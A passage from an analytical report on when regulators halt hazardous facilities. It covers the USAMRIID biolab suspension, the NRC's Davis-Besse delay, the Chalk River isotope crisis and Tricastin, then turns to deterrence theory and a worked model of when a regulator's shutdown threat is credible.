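| USAMRIID, 2019 | Inspectors and the institute | Two breaches of containment | Four months in full, eight in all | Press reports within weeks | Partly |
| Texas A&M, 2007 | An outside group | Workers exposed | At least seven months | Named from the start | Probably |
| CDC laboratory, 2007 | Not known | "Serious safety violations" | About three years | Secret for years | Not known |
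| Unnamed, February 2021 | Inspectors | Failures under seven sections of the rules | Not known | Name withheld | Not known, but diagnostic work was exempt |
| Unnamed, March 2021 | The laboratory | Could not account for its stocks | Not known | Name withheld | Not known |

Laboratories could conclude from the first column that reporting accidents is riskier than hiding them. USAMRIID reported its two breaches and lost its registration within days of the second, while Texas A&M did not report its lapses and kept working until an outsider discovered them. But FSAP did not suspend the laboratory with the inventory problem after its first or second report. It acted when the same fault returned despite repeated assurances. Texas A&M also paid far more than laboratories normally did. A laboratory that thinks it may be found out therefore still has some reason to report an accident, and a stronger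 reason to prevent it from happening again.

Some of the suspensions fit poorly with the "imminent danger" test in FSAP's severity spectrum. In the 2021 letters, officials relied on the regulations' broader power to suspend a laboratory that does not meet the requirements. The February letter came four weeks after the inspection ended, a strange delay if the danger had been imminent. The March suspension was for bad records and broken promises. FSAP seems willing to suspend a laboratory because it no longer trusts the people running it, much as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

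Publicity depended little on how serious the violations were. CDC at first declined to explain the USAMRIID shutdown, citing national security, and the findings came out only after local journalists obtained them. Maryland's senators complained that the Army had never told them about the order (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Cardin, Trone Press Army for Answers on Shutdown*) and wanted to know what had gone wrong and when the institute would reopen. The unnamed laboratories faced no such questions, so their penalty was almost entirely the lost work.

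### Stopping an institution the state needs

CDC suspended USAMRIID even though the institute was important to national security and hard to replace. The Army describes it as the only laboratory in the Defense Department equipped for work at biosafety level 4. It also belonged to the Laboratory Response Network, which helps the country respond to biological attacks and other health emergencies. During the suspension, it had to tell the network and CDC what it could no longer do, according to the Pandora Report (2019), a biodefence newsletter.

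Several things made the suspension easier to tolerate. A few other American institutions had maximum-containment laboratories, though they could not necessarily take over the Army's projects. The suspension covered only select agents, so if Franz and Miller's estimate is right, most of the institute's budget was unaffected. No emergency in 2019 specifically required the institute's work on Ebola or plague. The virus that caused the 2020 emergency was not a select agent, so CDC never had to decide whether to stop the institute from working on the pathogen the country most needed it to study.

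Reopening in stages also made it easier for CDC to be strict. A regulator that can only allow full operation or close a laboratory completely will come under pressure to give way as soon as some of the work becomes urgent. By approving one set of studies at a time, CDC could let the most valuable work resume early and hold back the rest until the institute improved. This method requires a regulator that can judge individual studies and inspect repeatedly, and each decision gives the owner another chance to lobby.

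There is no evidence that CDC relaxed its standards to grant the final approval, but the timing invites suspicion. Defense Secretary Mark Esper visited the institute on 17 March 2020 to discuss the coronavirus, and CDC restored the institute's full registration ten days later. Four members of Congress from Maryland announced the decision. One of them, Senator Chris Van Hollen, said they had "fought hard" to get the institute the resources it needed to win CDC's approval (Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020)). Helping a laboratory meet the regulator's conditions is very different from pressing the regulator to drop them, and CDC had been expanding the permitted work since November. CDC did not immediately answer Roll Call's questions about the decision.

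USAMRIID and its regulator both belonged to the federal government, and Edwin, the director of CDC's side of FSAP, had worked for both. He had spent eight years at USAMRIID, where he was responsible for its compliance with the select-agent rules, before CDC hired him in 2016. CDC's inspectors visited the steam plant every year and missed its disrepair. Edwin told Young that he had not known of any leaks or corrosion while he worked at the institute. His old ties may have made CDC too trusting before the flood, but FSAP still suspended his former employer twice in just over a year.

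The Army was also an unusually cooperative owner. It had no shareholders to protect and could not threaten to move its laboratory abroad. It required its own approval as well as CDC's before studies could restart, and the Pentagon withheld money from the institute instead of defending it. A private owner losing revenue would have had much more reason to fight the order in court or in Congress.

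## Official inquiries into decisions where stopping was costly

FirstEnergy, the private owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, resisted a shutdown in the autumn of 2001. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by 31 December, but it gave way and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general and GAO both investigated the decision, so much more is public about it than about most of the agency's choices.

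### The order the NRC drafted

The reactor's lid, or vessel head, is a steel cap about six inches thick that helps hold in hot water at very high pressure. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it, carrying the machinery that raises and lowers the control rods. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack that went all the way around could let the pressure force the nozzle out of the lid. Cooling water would pour out through the hole, and the fuel could melt if the backup systems failed.

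In August 2001 the NRC wrote to the owners of all 69 reactors of this general type. It considered twelve at high risk of cracking or already cracked, and asked their owners either to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or to explain why waiting would be safe. A proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. By November the owners of ten had done the inspection or agreed to do it. The NRC gave the owner of the eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan, 19 extra days because the reactor had already been idle for about a month that autumn.

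FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might strain the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation, and that the specialised inspection equipment was hard to book. It also relied on its own past inspections. The most recent, in 2000, had missed 24 of the 69 nozzles, according to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical report from July 2002. FirstEnergy said that deposits of boric acid, a chemical dissolved in the cooling water, had hidden them.

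The evidence of cracks at Davis-Besse was strong but indirect. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that between one and nine of its nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence allowed no leak from this part of the reactor and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours of finding one, but nobody could confirm a leak without stopping the reactor to inspect it.

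On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office, who had the authority to sign shutdown orders, sent the draft order to the agency's executive director. He wrote in his covering memo that protection of the public "cannot be assured" without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the executive director forwarded the order to the commissioners and told them that staff would wait at least five working days before issuing it.

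### How the order became a compromise

On about 27 November, an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear president that the shutdown order was with the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to bring its planned shutdown forward to 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, postpone maintenance on safety equipment, and dedicate an operator to switching on emergency cooling after an accident.

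One NRC official told GAO that the concessions were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would barely slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after accepting the offer, they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November and voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order. Three chose the order. The official running the meeting then asked them to vote on whether a nozzle was likely to fly out, or another serious safety event to occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

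Changing the question made agreement much easier. The NRC's rules let it act when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. The second vote was on whether an accident was probable within seven weeks, and even a badly run reactor would nearly always pass that test.

The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. The NRC kept no list of who attended the meeting and no record of their reasoning. It promised FirstEnergy a written explanation and sent it a year later. Two days after the meeting, staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for decisions about risk.

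### What the inspection found

When FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles, it found 24 cracks in five of them. Nine went right through the metal, but only one ran around a nozzle, for a little over an inch. The cracking was milder than the NRC had estimated.

In March workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor's lid and found an unexpected cavity underneath. Water leaking through a cracked nozzle had carried the acid onto the lid, where it ate through the steel down to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. The NRC had known for decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, but one of its engineers said that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen".

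### The inspector general and the chairman

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay mainly to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Staff told investigators that they had taken the cost into account, and one manager had written in an email that it would be "punitive" to shut a plant at once and leave it waiting a month for inspection equipment. The reactor director defended weighing such costs as long as safety came first, since one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees. Deregulation of the electricity industry had also made forced shutdowns more expensive for owners, because shareholders now bore more of the cost and customers less.

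The NRC's inspector general found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, a far higher standard than the law required. By contrast, the NRC had closed Peach Bottom in 1987 on initial findings. In the Davis-Besse case, a senior NRC official admitted that litigation was burdensome and that the agency hesitated when a case was "gray".

The NRC could apparently have stopped the reactor by asking firmly, without a court fight. FirstEnergy's nuclear president told investigators that he had promised the director to shut the plant without an order if NRC staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. He had good reason to look cooperative by then, but the director confirmed the company's promise.

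The deadline weakened the NRC's position. Staff had chosen 31 December to give owners five months to book equipment and plan an outage. When the order reached the commissioners' assistants, they asked why a plant that was safe enough on 31 December would be too dangerous on 5 January. Staff had no good answer, because they had already allowed a grace period for the owners' convenience.

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for all the commissioners within ten days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted the other only in part. He argued that the August letter had always let owners justify a later date, that staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks. He considered it unfair to judge the decision by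 the corrosion, which nobody had known about. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

He was right about hindsight, because a decision about cracks can be reasonable even if something else turns out to be wrong with the plant. But the unanimity he cited came from the second vote, and he did not mention the three people who had wanted the order.

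Chairman Meserve and the reactor director also disagreed about whether the threat had been real. The director told investigators that he had not been ready to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve wrote that no senior official remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. In its 2004 written reply to GAO, the NRC denied that it had dropped the order because it lacked a legal basis, which supports Meserve on that point.

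The threat had some effect, whether or not it was real. In a compromise, FirstEnergy shut down 47 days after the NRC's deadline and 42 days before the date it had wanted. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* argues that the threat worked better on Dominion Energy, persuading it to stop two reactors in Virginia, Surry 2 and North Anna 2, before the deadline.

### A disputed risk estimate

In its 2004 report, GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant. Staff had used guidance for reviewing licence changes, which lists the five principles but does not weight them or include instructions for when a plant fails some of them. The records were so poor that GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. GAO also found nothing to support or refute the inspector general's conclusion about money.

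GAO also reconstructed the NRC's estimate of the risk, which had two steps:

- The NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year (0.02).
- FirstEnergy put the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370 (0.0027).

Multiplying the two gives 0.000054, or about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would not normally approve a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimate was more than five times that limit.

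NRC (2004) disputed this in its reply to a draft of the report, arguing that GAO had mistaken an intermediate step for the result. The reactor would run for only about seven more weeks, so the agency scaled the annual figure down to about 5 in a million. That falls within a range where its guidance allows approval after further analysis. Seven weeks is about 13% of a year, which would give 7 in a million, but that is still in the same range.

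The disagreement is about whether to compare a short exception with a limit on annual risk. The NRC had reason to adjust for time, because otherwise seven weeks of operation would look as dangerous as a year. But any risk looks small over a short enough period, and a regulator that reasons this way could approve one brief extension after another. GAO also found that a separate NRC guideline, for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits, treats a total increase in risk above 5 in 10 million as unacceptable. The NRC's preferred figure was ten times higher. Officials answered that they had accepted much greater risks at other plants, but this offers little reassurance.

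The estimate's omissions were a bigger problem. GAO's consultants, three nuclear engineering professors, criticised the NRC for ignoring corrosion and for not calculating the estimate's uncertainty, which they thought would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value. A staff briefing quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* put the added risk between about 1 and 130 in a million per year. The estimate's influence on the decision is also unclear, since some officials told GAO they had relied on it and one said he had ignored it.

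GAO recommended specific guidance on shutdowns. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that senior managers would decide the unusual ones. The agency later softened its position, and its *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020) presents itself and an instruction on safety orders as the answer to GAO's recommendations, although the instruction dates from December 2003, five months before GAO's report. The 2020 document tells staff to record their assumptions and warns managers against favouring the status quo, but it sets no fixed weights for the different factors because the NRC thinks cases vary too much.

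### Two years shut

The NRC had hesitated to interrupt Davis-Besse's operation for a few weeks, but once the plant had stopped, the agency kept it shut for two years. A confirmatory action letter of 13 March 2002 required the plant to stay closed until the NRC approved a restart, which it did on 8 March 2004 with a confirmatory order attached. The NRC also required annual independent assessments for five years and continued extra inspections through 2009.

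The outage cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement power (Los Angeles Times, 2004). In April 2005, the NRC fined the company a record $5.45 million for the damage to the lid and for deliberately giving the agency inaccurate information (NRC, 2006). The fine was less than 1% of the cost of the outage.

The Justice Department obtained a larger penalty in January 2006, when the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer a criminal prosecution. The company also admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running past 31 December. More than $23 million of the payment was fines, and the rest went to community projects. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) quotes an official who said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had earned through the delay.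 Prosecutors said FirstEnergy could not legally pass either penalty on to its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

If the company earned roughly $23 million from the extra 47 days, the NRC saved it about $500,000 a day by giving way, a loss that a large utility could have absorbed. As the NRC told GAO, a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, so the delay did not cause the $600 million cost. The delay's main harm to the public was seven more weeks of operation with a hole in the reactor lid.

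FirstEnergy's false statements only partly excuse the NRC. They help explain why the agency missed the corrosion, but they are a weaker explanation for why it dropped the shutdown order. The NRC's task force thought accurate information might have exposed the corrosion a few months sooner. But staff had already judged the company's photographs too poor to justify an exception, and had drafted the order without trusting the company's account of past inspections.

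### Chalk River, 2007

Canada's nuclear regulator held firm, and Parliament overruled it. The reactor at Chalk River in Ontario produced more than half of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive materials doctors use in scans and some treatments (Physics World, *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief*, 2008). Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a federally owned company, ran it. The reactor's licence required two cooling pumps to have a backup power supply that would keep working after an event such as an earthquake. In November 2007 it emerged that the pumps were not connected to such a supply.

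The reactor stayed shut, and hospitals began to run out of isotopes. Linda Keen, president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, objected to a restart before the company had met the licence conditions. *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (Parliament of Canada, 2007) took effect on 12 December and let the company run the reactor for 120 days despite certain conditions of its licence.

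On 15 January 2008 the government removed Keen as president, after she and Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, had publicly exchanged critical letters. Ministers had argued that the shortage endangered patients more than the reactor endangered the public. They justified her removal by citing a serious erosion of faith in her leadership, according to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*.

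Keen saw it as a dismissal "without reason or cause". Her term was due to run until November 2010. In a parliamentary committee transcript on openparliament.ca, a member told the minister that his letter to Keen contained no allegation of personal misconduct or poor performance, and that nobody had made one in her seven years in the post. Keen remained an ordinary member of the commission until September 2008, when she resigned and described that position as an "artificial creation" (CTV News' *Ex nuclear safety chief resigns from demoted role*).

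Keen challenged her removal in court and lost. The government did not have to prove misconduct because she had served as president "at pleasure", according to Chase (2009), in *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules*. The government had ended only her designation as president, not her membership (Federal Court of Canada, *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment*, 2009). The court did not decide whether she had been right about the pumps.

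The restart law is easier to defend than the dismissal. A nuclear regulator has no special expertise in weighing cancelled scans against earthquake risk, and when an elected parliament overrules it openly and for a limited time, parliament takes responsibility for the choice. But by January the reactor already had legal permission to run, so removing Keen did nothing for patients. The government could answer that it objected to her handling of the crisis, not her view of the pumps, but her successors would have found it hard to tell which had led to her dismissal.

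The law also did not reduce the world's dependence on one old reactor. A leak closed the reactor again in May 2009 for about fifteen months, causing another isotope shortage.

### Tricastin, 2017

France's nuclear safety authority stopped all four reactors at the Tricastin plant at once and kept them shut until it was satisfied. The plant belonged to Électricité de France (EDF), a mostly state-owned company that ran every power reactor in the country, and nuclear power supplied about 70% of French electricity. Tricastin stands beside a canal in the Rhône valley, and in 2017 investigations showed that part of the canal's embankment might collapse in a severe earthquake. The water could then flood the site, cut off power and cooling to all four reactors, and hamper the emergency response.

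EDF proposed to strengthen the embankment but didn't think the reactors needed to stop in the meantime. In late September the authority ordered EDF to shut them down anyway. EDF complied and did the work, and the authority allowed the reactors to restart in early December, about ten weeks after its order, as winter demand was rising.

The French authority had no more proof than the NRC did at Davis-Besse. Nobody could show that the embankment would fail, and the relevant earthquake was very unlikely in any given autumn. But the authority asked whether the plant could withstand the earthquake that its safety case assumed. If it had asked whether an accident was probable before EDF finished the repairs, as NRC staff asked about the nozzles, it would presumably have let the reactors run.

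### The removal of an NRC commissioner in 2025

On 13 June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, from the NRC. Hanson said the president had acted without cause. Under the 1974 law that created the NRC, the president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House did not publicly allege any of these. It defended the president's authority over the executive branch and said organisations are more effective when their leaders work towards the same goals.

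The removal had no known link to an enforcement case. It came three weeks after the executive order directing the agency to revise its oversight of reactors, and the dispute seems to have been about who controls the NRC's policy. The removal is therefore much weaker evidence that presidents punish regulators for shutting plants than Keen's dismissal is.

Commissioners' job security still matters for future shutdowns, because NRC staff must consult them before some decisions to stop a plant. The commissioners did not have to approve the Davis-Besse order, but sceptical questions from their assistants still shook the staff's confidence. Commissioners who think they could lose their jobs over a policy disagreement have more reason to ask such questions when a shutdown would anger the White House. Outsiders cannot tell whether any have done so since June 2025.

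### What made stopping harder or easier

The availability of substitutes probably mattered most. To replace Tricastin's power, EDF had more than fifty other reactors, and France could import electricity. The main medical isotope from Chalk River loses half its radioactivity in under three days, so hospitals could not stockpile it, and the few other reactors that made it could not quickly fill the gap. Davis-Besse was much more like Tricastin. FirstEnergy warned about winter supply in one part of Ohio, but the region managed without the plant for the next two years.

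Chalk River is also a partial exception to the lesson from earlier American shutdowns that a regulator is strongest once a plant has stopped. The Canadian commission had that advantage but lost it within weeks, because every day of delay hurt patients outside the dispute. A regulator can let an owner's losses mount for a long time, but once the public bears the losses, politicians will start to ask whether the rule is worth it.

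State-owned reactors were shut down in both countries, but the governments responded differently. The French state lost money while EDF's reactors stood idle, yet it did not intervene. In Canada, the minister responsible for the regulator belonged to the government that owned the reactor, and he sided with its operator. The French authority's commissioners served fixed six-year terms, while the Canadian government could remove Keen as president at will. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from job security and how much from the isotope shortage.

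A shutdown is also easier to order when the repair is clear and limited. EDF knew which stretch of embankment it had to strengthen, and the authority could check the work and allow the reactors to restart. At Davis-Besse, the NRC was asking for an inspection that might have found nothing. One official told the inspector general that staff had considered how much an order would cost FirstEnergy, particularly if the nozzles turned out to be sound. Regulators have a reason to wait, because they must explain an expensive mistake if they stop a plant and find no fault, but usually face no consequences for delay.

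### Decisions that nobody investigates

The NRC gave D.C. Cook an extension in the same month as Davis-Besse. No hole was found in D.C. Cook's reactor lid, and no inspector general examined the decision. NRC officials told GAO that they used the Davis-Besse process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and hardly any of those led to an inquiry. The Davis-Besse reports are therefore weak evidence of how often the NRC gives way to an owner's financial concerns, although they do show how it can happen.

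Successful shutdowns leave even less evidence. The French order at Tricastin meant that EDF lost ten weeks of electricity from four reactors. No earthquake came, so nobody can say whether the embankment would have held, making the shutdown unnecessary, or failed, possibly causing a disaster. The same is true of the ten reactors that met the NRC's deadline in 2001. Some of their owners may have been protecting the public and others merely avoiding a dispute, but no official body had any reason to find out.

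## Theory and statistics on whether rare sanctions deter

Case histories cannot show how many violations the threat of a shutdown prevents, because a company that obeys out of fear creates no case to study. Economists and legal scholars instead work out when a threat should change a company's behaviour, then look for the effect in records of violations.

### Expected penalties

The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. It assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. A company that is indifferent to risk therefore complies if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds the gain from the violation.

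Suppose a reactor's owner can save $2 million by putting off a repair, and the regulator has a 10% chance of noticing. Only a penalty above $20 million would deter the owner, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million. The NRC's maximum fine of $372,240 per violation per day is far too small unless it accrues for weeks. A 30-day shutdown would cost the owner of a large reactor about $28.8 million in sales, which is enough to deter.

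That calculation assumes that the regulator always closes a plant when it notices the violation. If the owner thinks it would do so only one time in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to $28,800 (0.1 × 0.01 × $28.8 million), and the owner saves much more than that by putting off the repair. The deterrent effect of even a sanction this large depends as much on how likely the owner thinks the regulator is to impose it as on what it would cost.

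Becker's reasoning can also justify rare sanctions. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very severely. Offenders who dislike risk would fear the rare, severe penalty more than a frequent, mild one with the same average. But Becker thought that real criminals probably liked risk, because studies of serious crimes had found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime rates more than the length of the sentence did.

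He also saw that a harsher penalty can weaken deterrence by making punishment less likely, because judges and juries may refuse to convict if they find the penalty excessive. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out.

Becker also distinguished punishments by their cost to everyone other than the offender. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society as a whole loses little. Prison hurts the prisoner and also costs taxpayers money. A shutdown is closer to prison, since customers and workers lose something that nobody else gains. It is therefore an expensive punishment, although it removes the hazard while it lasts.

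### The deterrence trap

Becker's rule fails when the necessary penalty is more than the company can pay. Coffee's *No Soul to Damn* (1981) calls this the "deterrence trap". Its example is a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. The fine would have to be at least $12.5 million ($1 million ÷ 0.08) to deter the crime, which is more than the company is worth. Prison might still deter an individual who couldn't pay the fine, but a corporation can't be imprisoned.

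Small licensees are the most likely to fall into the trap. A radiography firm with few assets would lose little more from a $10 million fine than from a $1 million fine. The NRC's ceiling is lower still, because its policy is to avoid fines that would put a licensee out of business. Closing the firm stops it from repeating the violation but only partly solves the problem, because its owners still can't lose more than the firm is worth.

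Coffee doubted that a penalty would deter the people who make a company's decisions, even if the company could afford to pay it. A middle manager might face a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target, against a 40% chance that the authorities would catch the company breaking the law. The company would probably want the manager to obey the law, but the manager might prefer to break it. Coffee also cited role-playing experiments in which business people took bigger risks in small groups than they did alone, which weakens the case for relying on managers' fear of a remote disaster.

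Coffee argues that severe corporate penalties hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The penalty falls on shareholders and creditors, then on workers who lose their jobs, and perhaps on customers through higher prices. A company facing a large fine can warn politicians, unions and local leaders that it may have to close a plant, and they will lobby on its behalf. In one 1979 case, the layoff of 1,500 workers was decisive in persuading the Federal Trade Commission to accept an outcome it had gone to court to prevent. Coffee was writing about fines, but his argument applies with more force to a shutdown, which harms workers and customers immediately.

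### Why companies comply anyway

Companies violate environmental rules far less often than they would if they strictly followed Becker's rule. *Regulatory dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, summarises a puzzle that the economist Winston Harrington set out in 1988. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it finds, and those it does pursue face penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies comply much of the time.

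Harrington's answer was that companies care about how the regulator will treat them later. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model, in which the regulator uses each company's record to place it in one of two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines.

An invented example shows how this creates leverage. Complying costs a company $100 a month. In the lenient group, the regulator inspects 10% of companies each month and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it inspects half of the companies each month, fines violators $150, and moves those it finds in compliance back to the lenient group. The expected fine in the strict group is only $75 a month, less than the cost of complying, so a company looking only one month ahead would break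 the rules.

Over the long run, though, violating every month would keep the company in the strict group at $75 a month. If it violates only in the lenient group, it spends about a sixth of its time in the strict group (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5)) and pays an average of about $17 a month. It therefore complies in the strict group to get back to the lenient one. The method's weakness is that this company still breaks the rules five months out of six.

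In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory version of this game, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the gap. Real managers may respond to the general prospect of closer attention without working out the best strategy. The NRC's oversight of reactors uses similar leverage, because a plant with worse findings gets more inspections until it improves. A utility may care more about ending the extra inspections than about any fine.

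Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation, in which the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. The NRC's mediated settlements look similar, so when the agency doesn't fine a licensee, it may have given up the fine to get wider repairs.

Leniency can also backfire. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that when deterrence is weak and breaking the law pays, discounts for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. Managers' pay contracts often weaken enforcement too. These results are theoretical and matter most for deliberate corner-cutting. A hospital that mislabels a radioactive source gains almost nothing from the mistake, so forgiving it is unlikely to encourage others.

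### The enforcement pyramid

The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known defence of regulators who seldom punish, and later developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* starts from his view that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, while some obey only when it is profitable. Companies of the second kind will exploit a regulator that relies entirely on persuasion, but a regulator that mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of the first kind and spend its time in court.

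Braithwaite's solution is a pyramid of responses. The regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if the company refuses to cooperate, first to a warning letter, then to a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the licence. If the company reforms, the regulator forgives it. Most cases end at persuasion because both sides know the regulator can escalate. On this view, the harshest sanction can deter companies for years without being used.

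In a survey of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a cluster that they called "benign big guns", agencies that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over private banks, and other agencies could close a broadcaster or stop production on an oil rig. One lawyer described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a timid regulator would have fitted the same description.

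One objection is that a sanction may be too drastic to use. If a regulator can only take a television station off the air or do nothing, the station's owner knows that it will nearly always do nothing. Braithwaite agrees, which is why he wants the middle steps. They let a regulator respond to each refusal with a slightly harsher sanction, so it never has to go straight from a letter to the most drastic one. If it does get that far, it has a long record of refusals to justify its decision.

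The two American agencies have different gaps in their enforcement pyramids. The NRC has many steps, but their costs differ greatly. At Peach Bottom, the shutdown cost about 500 times as much as the six earlier fines combined. FSAP can't impose fines itself, but its immediate actions are a better middle step.

Explicit threats and coercive enforcement can also reduce compliance, according to earlier research cited in *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance. The study also cites work in which small financial incentives crowded out people's wish to do the right thing. These findings support Braithwaite's preference for starting gently. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the "benign big gun" as a general theory, on the evidence that peaceful resistance movements succeed more often than armed ones. That evidence seriously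 limits the theory if the top of the pyramid is violence, but it has little bearing on licences.

The American nuclear industry also regulates itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats it as a surprising success and credits it with helping to transform the industry's safety standards. INPO could not fine a utility or take away its licence. Utilities took its criticism seriously partly because, if they ignored it, they might soon have to deal with the NRC, which could do both.

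If that is right, weakening the NRC would weaken INPO too. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 roundtable, concluded that developments over the previous year had together challenged the NRC's independence. It suggested that INPO and the industry's trade association could publicly support a strong regulator. This would be in their own interest, because one badly run plant can damage every other owner's business.

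### When a regulator would carry out the threat

A threat is credible if the regulator would still choose to carry it out when the time came. That choice can be written as a simple condition. The regulator stops a licensee only if

*expected harm averted > cost of the stop to the public + political cost to the regulator.*

The expected harm averted is the chance of an accident during the stop multiplied by the damage the accident would do. The political cost is the amount of public money the regulator would give up to avoid the trouble it would bring on itself by ordering the stop. Shimshack and Ward (2018) describe such costs as significant and attribute them to pressure from communities, industry and politicians.

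If a 1,000-megawatt reactor has a fault that gives it a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $100 billion accident over the next 90 days, the expected harm is $50 million. Shutting it down for those 90 days would lose 2.16 million megawatt-hours. If other plants can replace them for an extra $10 each, the shutdown costs the public $21.6 million. A political cost of $10 million would bring the total to $31.6 million, which is less than the expected harm, so the regulator orders the shutdown.

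Suppose the same expected harm comes from the only supplier of something hospitals need. The table uses invented figures for a full shutdown and for a partial one that removes four-fifths of the danger while letting the most urgent work continue.

| | Replaceable reactor | Sole supplier, full stop | Sole supplier, partial stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | $50 million | $50 million | $40 million |
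| Cost to the public | $21.6 million | $400 million | $20 million |
| Political cost | $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Does the regulator act? | Yes | No | Yes |

The sole supplier would have to be ten times as dangerous before a full shutdown was worthwhile, and its managers can work this out as easily as the regulator can. Chalk River's isotope reactor was in roughly this position. A partial shutdown makes the threat credible again by reducing both losses, which is the reasoning behind Braithwaite's middle steps.

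The condition leaves out the owner's lost revenue because most of it goes to the companies that supply the replacement power. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner would lose $86.4 million in sales. A regulator that also counted this loss, as the NRC's inspector general thought the agency had done at Davis-Besse, would get a total of $118 million and would let the reactor run.

The condition is also very sensitive to the estimate of risk. The NRC estimated that the added risk at Davis-Besse was about 5 in a million. Even if an accident cost $100 billion, the expected harm would be $500,000, far too little to justify closing a large reactor for weeks. American law does not require the NRC to make this calculation, because the agency must ensure adequate protection whatever the cost. The condition describes how a regulator under pressure is likely to behave, which may differ from what its legal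 duties require.

### What reputation adds

A regulator deals with the same companies for decades, and each company watches how it treats the others. Backing down once can therefore do more harm than the danger at a single plant.

Suppose the fault at the replaceable reactor were less serious, with an expected harm of $20 million. Stopping the reactor would cost $31.6 million, so a regulator that considered only this case would back down. But suppose backing down would lead the operators of 40 other reactors to take slightly more risk, adding $500,000 in expected harm per reactor, or $20 million in total. The benefit of stopping the reactor would then be $40 million, which exceeds the cost, so the regulator should stop it.

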